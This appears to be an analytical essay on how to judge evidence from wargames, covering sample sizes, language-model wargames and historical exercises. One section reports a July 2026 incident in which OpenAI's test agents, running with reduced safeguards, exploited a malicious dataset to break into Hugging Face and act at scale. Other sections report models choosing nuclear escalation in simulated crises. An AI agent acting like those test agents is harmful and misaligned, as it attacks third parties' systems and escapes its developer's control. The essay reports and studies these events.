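| This can happen | A committee halted training before it knew who had stolen the weights | One believable game, and a record showing that the players reached the decision themselves |
| Players often did this | Most committees halted training | Many separate games with different players, a definition fixed in advance, and a count that includes every game |
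| This design choice caused it | The newspaper deadline made committees more likely to halt training | Two versions that differ only in the deadline, groups assigned to them at random, and enough games of each |

Small changes in wording can change the claim. "Players halted training" describes what happened, "players tended to halt training" suggests a rate, and "deadlines push officials into halting training" is a causal claim. The last also replaces players with officials, which requires some reason to think the two would behave alike.

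### How many games are enough?

Suppose four committees play the stolen-model game and all four halt training. If only 40% of all the committees the organisers could have recruited would choose a halt, four halts in a row would still occur about 2.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The usual 95% interval for four out of four therefore runs from about 40% to 100%. A reader who sees that something happened in "all four runs", as in RAND's report on Robot Insurgency, can conclude that it is probably not rare, but not that it is nearly universal.

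Showing a cause takes many more games. Say half of committees halt training without a newspaper deadline and 80% halt with one. The organisers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference (statisticians call this 80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. A standard formula gives the number of games needed for each version:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.5)²

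The 0.65 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risk and power. The result is just over 38, so the organisers need 39 games of each version. With 12 players a game, the two versions together need 936 people. If the deadline raised the rate only from 50% to 65%, they would need about 170 games of each version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

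With four games of each version, almost any difference short of a complete reversal could plausibly be due to chance. Suppose two of four committees halt training without the deadline and all four halt with it. If the deadline had no effect and the eight results were shuffled at random, both committees that kept training would land in the no-deadline group 21% of the time. If none halted without the deadline and all four halted with it, the same shuffle would produce that split only once in 70 tries.

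### Why 48 players are not 48 results

Organisers can make a small series look larger by counting players instead of games. Four committees of 12 have 48 members, but each committee decides as a group, as the players in Robot Insurgency did. If a former deputy secretary persuades 11 colleagues to halt training, their agreement reflects one person's influence rather than 12 independent judgements.

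The size of the problem depends on how alike the members of a group are. This is measured by a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if players in the same game are no more alike than players in different games, and 1 if they always agree. The number of independent observations is roughly the number of players divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group. The 48 players are equivalent to about 15 independent people if *ρ* is 0.2, about seven if it is 0.5, and four if it is 1. Answers that players write on private cards before the discussion are less correlated, though everyone in the room has still heard the same briefing.

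Counting turns causes the same problem. Payne finds that opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, such as threats and strikes. Those actions came from 21 games among three models, and one long game can supply many of them, so they provide much less evidence than 268 independent tests of whether nuclear threats deter.

### SIGNAL and experimental wargaming

In experimental wargaming, researchers play a game many times, randomly varying one feature and holding everything else as steady as they can. Reddie and Goldblum used SIGNAL to ask whether tailored nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or a special effect such as an electromagnetic pulse, make nuclear use more likely.

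Three players, Green, Purple and Orange, compete on a map of hexagons in a web browser. They score by building, gathering resources and keeping their territory. In each round, they first place tokens to signal where they might act and lay cards face down. They then choose which cards to play, and finally collect income. Fixed rules decide every result, without an adjudicator. Green and Purple always have ordinary high-yield nuclear weapons, and in 216 of the 425 games they also have tailored ones. Orange never has nuclear weapons.

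Reddie and Goldblum found no significant difference between the two versions. Their published coefficients imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games both with and without tailored weapons. But even with 425 games, the study could have missed a real effect of about eight percentage points in either direction.

Players also knew that the fifth round was the last, so they could attack in it without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum drop each game's final round, the implied rates fall to about 66% with tailored weapons and 61% without. That gap is still not statistically significant, and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,450 games of each version. Reddie and Goldblum believed theirs was the largest wargame dataset yet collected.

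They then repeat the analysis with the 850 nuclear-armed players as the unit instead of the 425 games. For nuclear use, the estimated effect of the weapons is identical, the statistical measure of fit exactly doubles, and the margin of error shrinks by a factor of the square root of two. This is what would happen if someone entered each game's result twice, once for Green and once for Purple. The estimate looks more precise even though no games were added. The conclusion here doesn't change, because the effect is insignificant either way, but a borderline result could have become "significant" this way.

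SIGNAL is controlled enough to serve as an experiment, but that control removes much of what makes nuclear decisions hard. Countries are represented by colours, and a high-yield weapon destroys six hexagons. The players came from a university laboratory, an online marketplace for paid tasks and other convenient sources. Players in the Cold War games that Reid Pauly examined almost never used nuclear weapons, so the 73% figure is not a sound estimate of what states would do.

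The comparison between versions may still hold, as it may when students stand in for officials, but only if tailored weapons would affect reluctant and casual users in similar ways. Some critics argue that these weapons, by promising fewer civilian deaths, weaken the moral objection to using nuclear weapons. Players who feel little objection to destroying hexagons would show little of this effect, so SIGNAL may be unable to detect it.

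Researchers can keep more of the realism and accept fewer games. *Wargaming for International Relations* (2022), by Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider, sets out how to use wargames for research. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues cite it for their own design in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which 214 national security experts played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. In the first move, Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan, and each team sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the weapon has killed Chinese militia members, whatever the team recommended, and China either seeks to escalate or tries to preserve the status quo.

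The experts' choices changed with China's behaviour but not detectably with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. If the split was even, about 24 teams saw each level of accuracy, fewer than the 39 per level needed to distinguish a 50% rate from an 80% rate. The result therefore rules out only a very large effect. Scripting the second move helped make the teams' responses comparable, but it meant that the teams never dealt with the consequences of their own rules.

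### The defence of the single rich game

Many wargamers think a game can be worth running without dozens of repeats. Panda and Reddie argue that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players make their decisions. A debrief can bring out which intelligence they discounted, or how working in a team affected their aggression. Reddie is not opposed to experiments, since he also helped to design SIGNAL.

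Exploratory games are worth running because an experiment can only count outcomes its designers thought to list beforehand. If the wargame SIGNAL had no card for offering mutual inspections of arsenals, no number of games would show whether players wanted to make that offer.

If a player says in a debrief that the newspaper deadline weighed heavily, that is useful evidence about how the player understood the decision. But it can't establish that the committee would have chosen differently without the deadline, because nobody saw the committee decide without one. Testing how teams affect aggression, which is Panda and Reddie's own example, likewise requires a comparison with people who decide alone.

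League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, are much more critical of small games. They complain that most of the wargames they have reviewed that are presented as analytic lack adequate statistics and enough baseline runs for comparison. They concede that an experiment able to account for every difference among human players, adjudicators and rules would be too large even for a well-funded organisation.

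An AI policy office with money for ten sessions could reasonably divide it between two kinds of exercise. It could first run three open games with varied players to find a decision that surprises people. Seven more full games would be too few to measure how a deadline affects that decision, so the office could spend the remaining money on a much shorter exercise in which many small groups face only that decision. The short version would lack the build-up of a full game, so the organisers should check that its players give similar reasons for their choices.

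### Language models on every side

Language models seem to overcome these limits, because they can play hundreds of games in the time it takes to assemble one committee. In each simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model played eight invented nations interacting over 14 turns. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear strikes, and another language model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Those models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues also warn that the details of their instructions probably affected the models' behaviour.

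Payne's tournament produced far more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

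That figure counts a game if either side used the weapons. By model, the rate was 86% of games for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once by choice and twice through the accident rule.

Payne's appendix shows how much the rules favoured escalation. The side with the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ends the game. One side has the role of aggressor, and in some scenarios the instructions include a warning that the opportunity may not come again. Claude repeated that warning as a reason to press on. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but under the scoring, a side that conceded while its opponent held firm would lose territory.

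The rules can't explain everything, because the three models played differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne sees this as evidence that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. The warning is fair, but each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the tournament can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rest of the scenario. Payne acknowledges this, along with the small number of games.

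League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran their own test and at first got the opposite result. Their AI players represented two nuclear states in a border dispute, set their own goals and could attempt any move. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still avoided war. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

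This suggests that the objective, rather than a fixed trait of the models, may drive the escalation. Panda and Reddie offer another explanation, that models learn from strategic writing that is full of threats and resolve and says much less about backing down. Both could be true, since a model trained on that writing might draw on it only when told to win. League and Dawson ran three set-ups a few times each, and their games differed from Payne's in the freedom of the moves as well as in the goals. They say they can't tell which difference mattered.

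They propose an experiment to find out. It would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether the organisers or the players set the goals and whether moves come from a menu or are free. Playing each of the four combinations 39 times would take 156 games, in line with their estimate of a few hundred runs. This would be hard to do with officials but is a modest job with language models, and it ought to come before anyone bases policy on the 95%.

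### How the 95% travelled

One of Payne's results changed between the paper and Payne's own summary for King's College London. In the paper, opponents de-escalated after 18% of actions at or above the tactical nuclear threshold, and after 25% of all nuclear-level actions. The summary gives 25% as the rate after tactical nuclear use. This small slip makes nuclear use look slightly better at deterring opponents than the paper's figure does.

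AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) changes "95% of games" to "95% of the time" when describing how often language models reached for the nuclear trigger, which a reader could take to mean 95% of their decisions. It also defends the accuracy of a New York Post headline that called AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne's tournament had no human players, so any such comparison depends on other games with other rules. Semafor's much shorter *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) kept the essential caveat that the scenarios were extreme and the findings don't extend to the real world.

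Organisers can make misreporting less likely by writing a one-sentence summary themselves and including the limits in the same sentence. For Payne's games it might read: "In 20 of 21 games between three AI models, under rules that rewarded escalation, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons." That is less quotable, but a journalist would have to remove words to make it wrong.

### A thousand runs of one model

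Running the same model more times reduces chance variation but not the model's biases. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise wrong answer. Suppose 20% of real committees would order a risky cyberattack in some crisis, and a model playing the committee orders it 70% of the time. After 1,000 runs, the organisers could report a 95% interval of about 67% to 73%, far above the true 20%, and they could not detect the error from their data.

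Human players have biases too, but those biases vary from person to person. A second committee brings different careers and experiences, so its disagreement with the first is informative. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether giving simulated players different personalities would make a language model's games vary in a similar way. They had language models simulate teams in the same game their 214 experts played, running 80 games for each set-up. Changing the simulated players' ages, genders and professions made no significant difference, nor did describing a whole team as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

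Their simulated players also rarely disagreed. They made short statements and agreed, in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", even when told to argue. Longer simulated discussions generally led to more aggressive choices, so the researchers' choice of discussion length affected how warlike the teams appeared. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may well argue more convincingly. Only a new comparison with people could show whether newer models would also reproduce the range of decisions found among real officials.

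Lamparth and colleagues report considerable agreement between the models and the experts. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, they found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a gap of 15 percentage points would usually not be statistically significant. A count of matching actions can also hide a serious difference on one action. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

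Using several models helps, but three models are closer to three players than to 300, especially since they were trained on much of the same text. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson found that in a set of Napoleonic games, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. A model playing the Chinese government could likewise repeat what people have written about China, even after the players had changed the situation.

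None of this matters if the question is about the models themselves. League and Dawson expect governments to take advice from AI systems, and argue for using wargames to study how those systems decide. A thousand runs of the model a ministry intends to use are the right evidence for that, though organisers would learn little from them about the officials who receive its advice. Organisers of human games can also use models to rehearse. If removing one sentence from the briefing reverses a model's decision in most runs, they have good reason to test that sentence on people before finalising the script.

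### A checklist for reading an after-action report

1. **Who produced the result?** Look for the decision in the players' orders or words. If it appears only in a briefing, an inject or a ruling, the organisers supplied it.
2. **How many separate games support it?** Ignore totals of players, turns and hours until you have found this number, and check whether another report has already counted the same sessions.
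3. **Who played, and did anyone play twice?** Ten games with the same circle of people are worth less than ten with different ones.
4. **When did the organisers define what they counted?** A definition written after play deserves less trust, as does a theme that only one person identified in the notes.
5. **What is missing?** Look for abandoned games, changes of rules between runs, and players who rejected the scenario.
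6. **If players "often" did something, what is the count?** "Many players" could mean seven out of 50. For four games out of four, remember that the true rate could be as low as 40%.
7. **If something "led to" a decision, what did the organisers compare it with?** They need games without it that were otherwise the same. A player's explanation in the debrief is not a substitute.
8. **If something "made no difference", how big a difference could they have missed?** In a small series, the answer is usually a very big one.
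9. **What did the rules reward?** Check the scoring, the stated objectives, the menu of moves and whether players knew when the game would end.
10. **Were the players people or language models?** For models, look for the exact versions, the instructions and the number of different models, since the number of runs shows only how precisely the organisers measured them.
11. **Did the sponsor want this answer beforehand?** The finding may still be right, but look harder at the script and the debrief questions.
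12. **Does the summary match the results?** Find the sentence in the body that supports each headline claim, and note any "can" that has become "will" or any "players" who have become "officials".

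## Judging whether a game taught anything true or useful

An after-action report can pass every check on that list without showing whether the players understand AI any better or whether anyone did anything as a result of the game. Organisers often judge a game by an exit survey, which usually measures whether players enjoyed the day and sometimes whether they changed their minds. The survey can't measure whether what they learned was true, or what they did afterwards.

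### Four results and a measure for each

| Result | How to measure it in the stolen-model game | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Players enjoyed it | An anonymous rating, and the share who accept a second invitation | People can enjoy a game that misleads them |
| Players changed their beliefs | The same questions before play, straight after it and three months later, also put to a comparison group | The new belief may be further from the truth |
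| Players learned something correct | Questions with known answers, such as who can legally order a company to stop training, and forecasts that the organisers score later | People may never use what they know |
| Players acted differently | Their office's plans, appointments and spending six months later, set beside similar offices that have not yet played | An office can act promptly on a false lesson |

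Most organisers collect only the first kind of evidence. After the game with an AI-run Russia, for instance, Wolfe gathered participants' evaluations. These can show whether the opponent seemed realistic to the participants, but not whether they now understand Russia better.

Players can change their beliefs after a game without having learned anything true, as a hypothetical survey shows. Sixty officials sign up for the version of the stolen-model game in which dice decide whether the theft succeeds. The organisers randomly assign 20 to sessions where they have fixed the roll so that the theft succeeds, 20 to sessions where they have fixed it so that the theft fails, and 20 to read the same briefing and discuss it without playing. Before and after, everyone estimates the chance that somebody will steal the weights of a leading American model within two years.

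| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played, and the theft succeeded | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| Played, and the theft failed | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| Read the briefing only | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

If the organisers had run only the sessions with a successful theft, they would have seen a rise of 25 points and might have reported that the game taught officials to take theft seriously. But the people who only read the briefing rose by 10 points, so playing added 15 at most. Playing the other version took 15 points away. Averaged over all 40 players, the rise is 10 points, exactly what the briefing achieved without a game. These officials learned something from the briefing, and the game then moved them up or down according to a die. (A real study would need many more sessions, because players in the same room influence one another.)

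A lasting rise of 15 points also wouldn't show that the players had learned anything correct, since nobody yet knows whether a theft will happen. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If no theft occurs, an estimate of 55% scores about 0.30 and one of 40% scores 0.16. If a theft does occur, the scores are about 0.20 and 0.36. On a single question, whoever leaned the right way gets the better score, so the organisers would need 20 or 30 questions on different subjects. If the players learned more than the readers, their average score across the set should be lower.

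### What anyone has measured so far

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published such a study of an AI policy game, though the Intelligence Rising team has promised one for some time. CSER says that the team surveys players before and after the game and that papers will follow "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and others in their 2024 preprint, and said in the 2025 journal version that a study using surveys and interviews would appear "in due course".

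So far, the evidence about what these games teach consists mainly of impressions. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe that the game can change players' beliefs a great deal, makes dramatic change from AI easier to discuss at work, and teaches humility about planning. They describe these as impressions formed during and just after play. They also saw players' worries move from privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms towards catastrophe as a game went on, but that would happen in almost any group because the technology tree makes AI more powerful every turn. Players such as Steven Adler have described how playing changed their views, but they cannot know what a good briefing would have done instead.

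The nearest published measurement is from a talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and answered questions and counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares each person's answers before and after the event for the 89 people who completed both surveys. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median moved so far because people chose from seven ranges, and a few crossed a boundary near the middle.

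The study had no comparison group, but outside news probably doesn't explain the rise in estimates, because the event lasted only about an hour. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. It is harder to tell whether the audience learned anything. Kestin and Soares point out that those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as further evidence that people really changed their beliefs. It may be, but confidence is a poor guide to whether the new beliefs are accurate.

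Their breakdown by prior knowledge is more informative. Before the talk, newcomers and self-described experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten experts raised theirs and two lowered them. If newcomers had been catching up with what experts know, the two groups' estimates should not have diverged. Ten experts are too few to settle the question, and experts can be wrong, but the organisers of an AI game could easily make the same check.

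### SIGMA II-64 and the bombing of North Vietnam

Some older government games dealt with crises that later happened, so people can compare their lessons with events. The best-known American example is SIGMA II-64, which the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran in September 1964. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes it as a secret test of what would follow if the United States escalated the war in Vietnam. General Earle Wheeler led the team that played North Vietnam. According to the Hoover Institution, which held a panel on the SIGMA games, their participants also included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and Air Force General Curtis LeMay.

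The game belonged to a series that ran from 1962 to 1967. As War on the Rocks summarises the results, the United States could not win through strategic bombing alone or in a limited war, and it could not control escalation. Bombing led to a damaging war that was hard to leave and to political trouble at home and abroad, even when the organisers changed the scenario, the rules and the players.

Several of these officials had attended the games, so they did not need a report to learn what had happened. The United States nevertheless began sustained bombing in March 1965 and sent large numbers of ground troops. Wheeler, who had played Hanoi, was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff throughout the bombing campaign. Both War on the Rocks and the Hoover Institution find little evidence that the games changed policy.

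The Hoover panel asked whether officials had overlooked the lessons, dismissed them or concealed them. Officials could also have believed the game and bombed anyway, if they thought losing South Vietnam would be worse than a quagmire. A game in which one policy goes badly doesn't establish that another would go better. Officials also struggled to accept warnings that didn't come from games. A panellist at a Hoover Institution discussion recalled that in 1964 RAND told John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, how little support the Saigon government had. McNaughton couldn't believe it, and replied that if it was true, "we are fighting on the wrong side of this war".

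Hindsight makes the game look more predictive than it was. Kempster wrote ten years after the war ended, using an account by the official who had run the game, and called the results a "tantalizing hint that tragedy might have been avoided". Anyone who knows how the war went will notice the parts that came true. A fairer test would be to go through the final report of about 200 pages, list everything the game implied about the next few years, and mark each item right, wrong or unclear. The consistency of the whole series is also less impressive than it sounds, because the later games took place after the bombing had begun.

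Wheeler's team decided what Hanoi did in the game, and the control team ruled on what the bombs achieved. SIGMA II-64 is therefore good evidence that senior Americans could foresee in 1964 how the bombing might fail. It is much weaker evidence about whether games in general reveal more than their players could foresee on their own.

### Crimson Contagion and the pandemic

Crimson Contagion 2019 was closer to a drill. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it in stages over eight months, according to a City of Chicago (2019) presentation to its health board. HHS staff held an internal exercise in January, and Chicago and Illinois held theirs in April. The National Security Council, other federal agencies and the participating states attended a seminar in May. The main exercise ran from 13 to 16 August and added local agencies, companies and charities.

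The scenario's disease was H7N9, a bird flu that had begun to spread steadily between people. HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, writes that tourists carried it out of China and that by day 47 the scenario projected 110 million sick Americans. An online encyclopaedia's summary of the draft report adds 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead. It also lists the main findings: the federal government had too little money for a severe pandemic, participants were unsure which agency did what, and HHS had trouble getting accurate information to hospitals.

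Crimson Contagion's designers supplied the virus and the death toll, but the confusion came from the participants. Many of them would have handled a real pandemic, so their confusion is stronger evidence than most AI games can offer. RAND's players can say that a cabinet would lack a plan, but HHS could watch its own staff and partners try to use their plans.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October and marked for official use only. The department finished the final version in January 2020, after the real outbreak had started. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had known of the outbreak since 30 December. HuffPost repeats the Times's finding that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.

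HuffPost also remarks on the scenario's "eerie similarities" to COVID-19, but these came from the exercise's design rather than its findings. The organisers chose a respiratory virus from China because planners had long feared one. The complaint that officials ignored the findings is fair for some findings and harsh for others. In under three months, HHS could have settled which agency would lead, but it could hardly have obtained money from Congress and built up large stocks of equipment.

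Most of the lessons were not new, either. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded* describes a review of the 2014 Ebola response that found weaknesses even in measuring how fast that virus spread. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022), written by the president's political opponents, says that officials and experts had warned about poor planning for decades. An exercise that repeats a familiar warning may be accurate and still change nothing, because people already knew about the problem. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), from Congress's auditors, compares after-action findings with the COVID-19 response. That comparison is a better basis for judging exercises than a single exercise that happened to resemble the next disaster.

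### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which gave AI wargames a real event to be compared with. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing system, then gained wider access and took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had gone to the police. It did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own.

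The attack on Hugging Face supports part of what RAND's players concluded about attribution in Robot Insurgency. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, and the answer affected how it regarded the attack. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent, and The Record noted that the company might or might not withdraw its complaint. However, Hugging Face had contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, which weakens the case for putting attribution first. The players' main dilemma, whether to confront China or ask for its help, did not arise in this case.

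The finding that governments depend on developers has better support. Smith and colleagues report that the Robot Insurgency players expected to need expertise from AI companies and information from the owners of the affected networks. The European officials in the FlowGPT exercises had to rely on what the developer chose to share, according to Shamir and colleagues. In July, the developer identified the attacker. OpenAI says that an internal research model running with reduced safeguards carried out most of the attack. Because the model was internal, outsiders had no copy to examine.

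OpenAI also shaped the later inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed well before 7 July, which the public knows about from the company's own report. Still, outsiders were less helpless than the cabinet in the FlowGPT exercises, since Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages.

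The incident doesn't show whether the company neglected safety or missed the warnings while trying hard to be careful. It therefore doesn't prove another storyline, from Intelligence Rising, in which companies preach safety but neglect it internally.

One matching event can't validate a method. Victims of cyberattacks often don't know at first who attacked them, so a game about a cyberattack of unknown origin will match many real ones even if it is badly designed. RAND had also written nine scenarios by autumn 2025. If each independently had a 20% chance of resembling some event in the following year by luck, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%, and people then remember the one that matched.

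Organisers could guard against this by publishing predictions that later events could prove false. In 2025, RAND might have predicted that the next victim of a rogue AI agent would need more than three days to identify its source, that the victim would hold back its defences until it had done so, and that the developer would be the first to tell the victim. Judging by the July evidence, the first and third predictions would have been right and the second wrong. Scoring twenty incidents this way would give some evidence of how well the games predict real events.

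### Do AI games persuade more than they discover?

A sceptic can argue that AI games mostly spread beliefs their organisers already held. The organisers of Intelligence Rising are open about wanting to persuade. CSER's first listed aim for the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students. The charity that now runs it exists partly to raise awareness of AI risk. The designers also sped up AI progress in the game to surprise players.

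Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed the game, wrote in 2025 that, to their chagrin, its exaggerated pace of AI progress had turned out to be more accurate than their real estimates. If so, players who left expecting faster progress may well have been closer to the truth than when they arrived. But the designers picked the pace for its effect, so its accuracy was luck, and a game built to make players expect slow progress would have persuaded them just as well.

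All the RAND crises in this series begin with AI causing or threatening serious trouble. Emergency exercises have to assume an emergency, so this is reasonable as long as the organisers claim only to improve preparation, which is how RAND describes its purpose. But a scenario chosen by the organisers is not evidence that the crisis is likely, so the exercise misleads if players leave with a higher estimate of the danger or a report counts their alarm as a finding. Organisers can easily address this by asking players for the probability of the scenario before and after the game, and treating any rise as a side effect to correct in the debrief.

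Players' objections can also help test whether a game's scenario is realistic. Intelligence Rising players often resisted a future in which one company grows rich enough to control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this resistance as a common misconception. They allow that the players may have been realistic about markets, but also suggest a failure of imagination, pointing to the East India Company. A team that ran the game to learn something new would first record such resistance as possible evidence against the scenario.

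Funders can shape what is learned from wargames without altering any findings, because they choose which institutions and subjects to support, and few people have reason to pay for a dozen games in which AI proves manageable. The Intelligence Rising study was funded first by the Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk, and then by a private donation. About half its games were unpaid, so the facilitators had little financial reason to exaggerate. RAND paid for Robot Insurgency from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have supported work to reduce dangers from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and nothing in the report suggests otherwise.

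This problem is worse when the players are similar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept much of the criticism, noting that their players are mostly young, well educated and affluent, and that their three facilitators resemble one another. They are right that other teams in other places should build their own games, though a second team drawn from the same circle would add little.

The facilitators may also have persuaded themselves. They write that running the game has made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI, because the side that is behind so often attacks. But those attacks happened under their own rules and rulings, and almost anyone who watched them for several years would come to think them likely.

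A game can also change players' minds in ways its designers didn't intend. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), an article about Intelligence Rising, mentions a worry that treating AI development as a race will push companies towards dangerous choices. An official who spends four hours racing China in a game might leave wanting to slow AI development or wanting to win the race. If a survey measured only whether AI seems more dangerous to players, both results would count as a success.

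Games and forecasts can become circular evidence for each other. *AI 2027* drew partly on tabletop exercises, and a similar forecast now opens the AI Futures Project's own exercise and other people's adaptations of it. Suppose a designer believes that governments will react too late and writes rules that slow them down. Governments react late in 20 of 25 games. A forecast cites those games, a second team builds its scenario on the forecast, and governments react late in 20 more. All 40 results trace back to the first designer's belief, so they are not independent evidence for it.

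The AI Futures Project can fairly answer that it also used computing trends and many experts' opinions, and that its players can change what happens after the opening. This is a good answer for the speed of AI progress, because anyone can check the forecast against new models as they appear. It is weaker for how presidents and party leaders behave under pressure, where there are no comparable trends to extrapolate. Anyone who uses *AI 2027* as a scenario should mark which of its events came from data and which came from earlier games, and should not count it as confirmation when an event from an earlier game happens again.

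To check whether they can learn anything new from a game, organisers could give its rules, role cards and opening briefing to ten people who will not play and ask them to predict the findings. If most of them predict a result, such as treaties collapsing or players asking for better attribution, the materials probably produced it. A result that none of them predicted is worth testing again, ideally by a team that doubts it.
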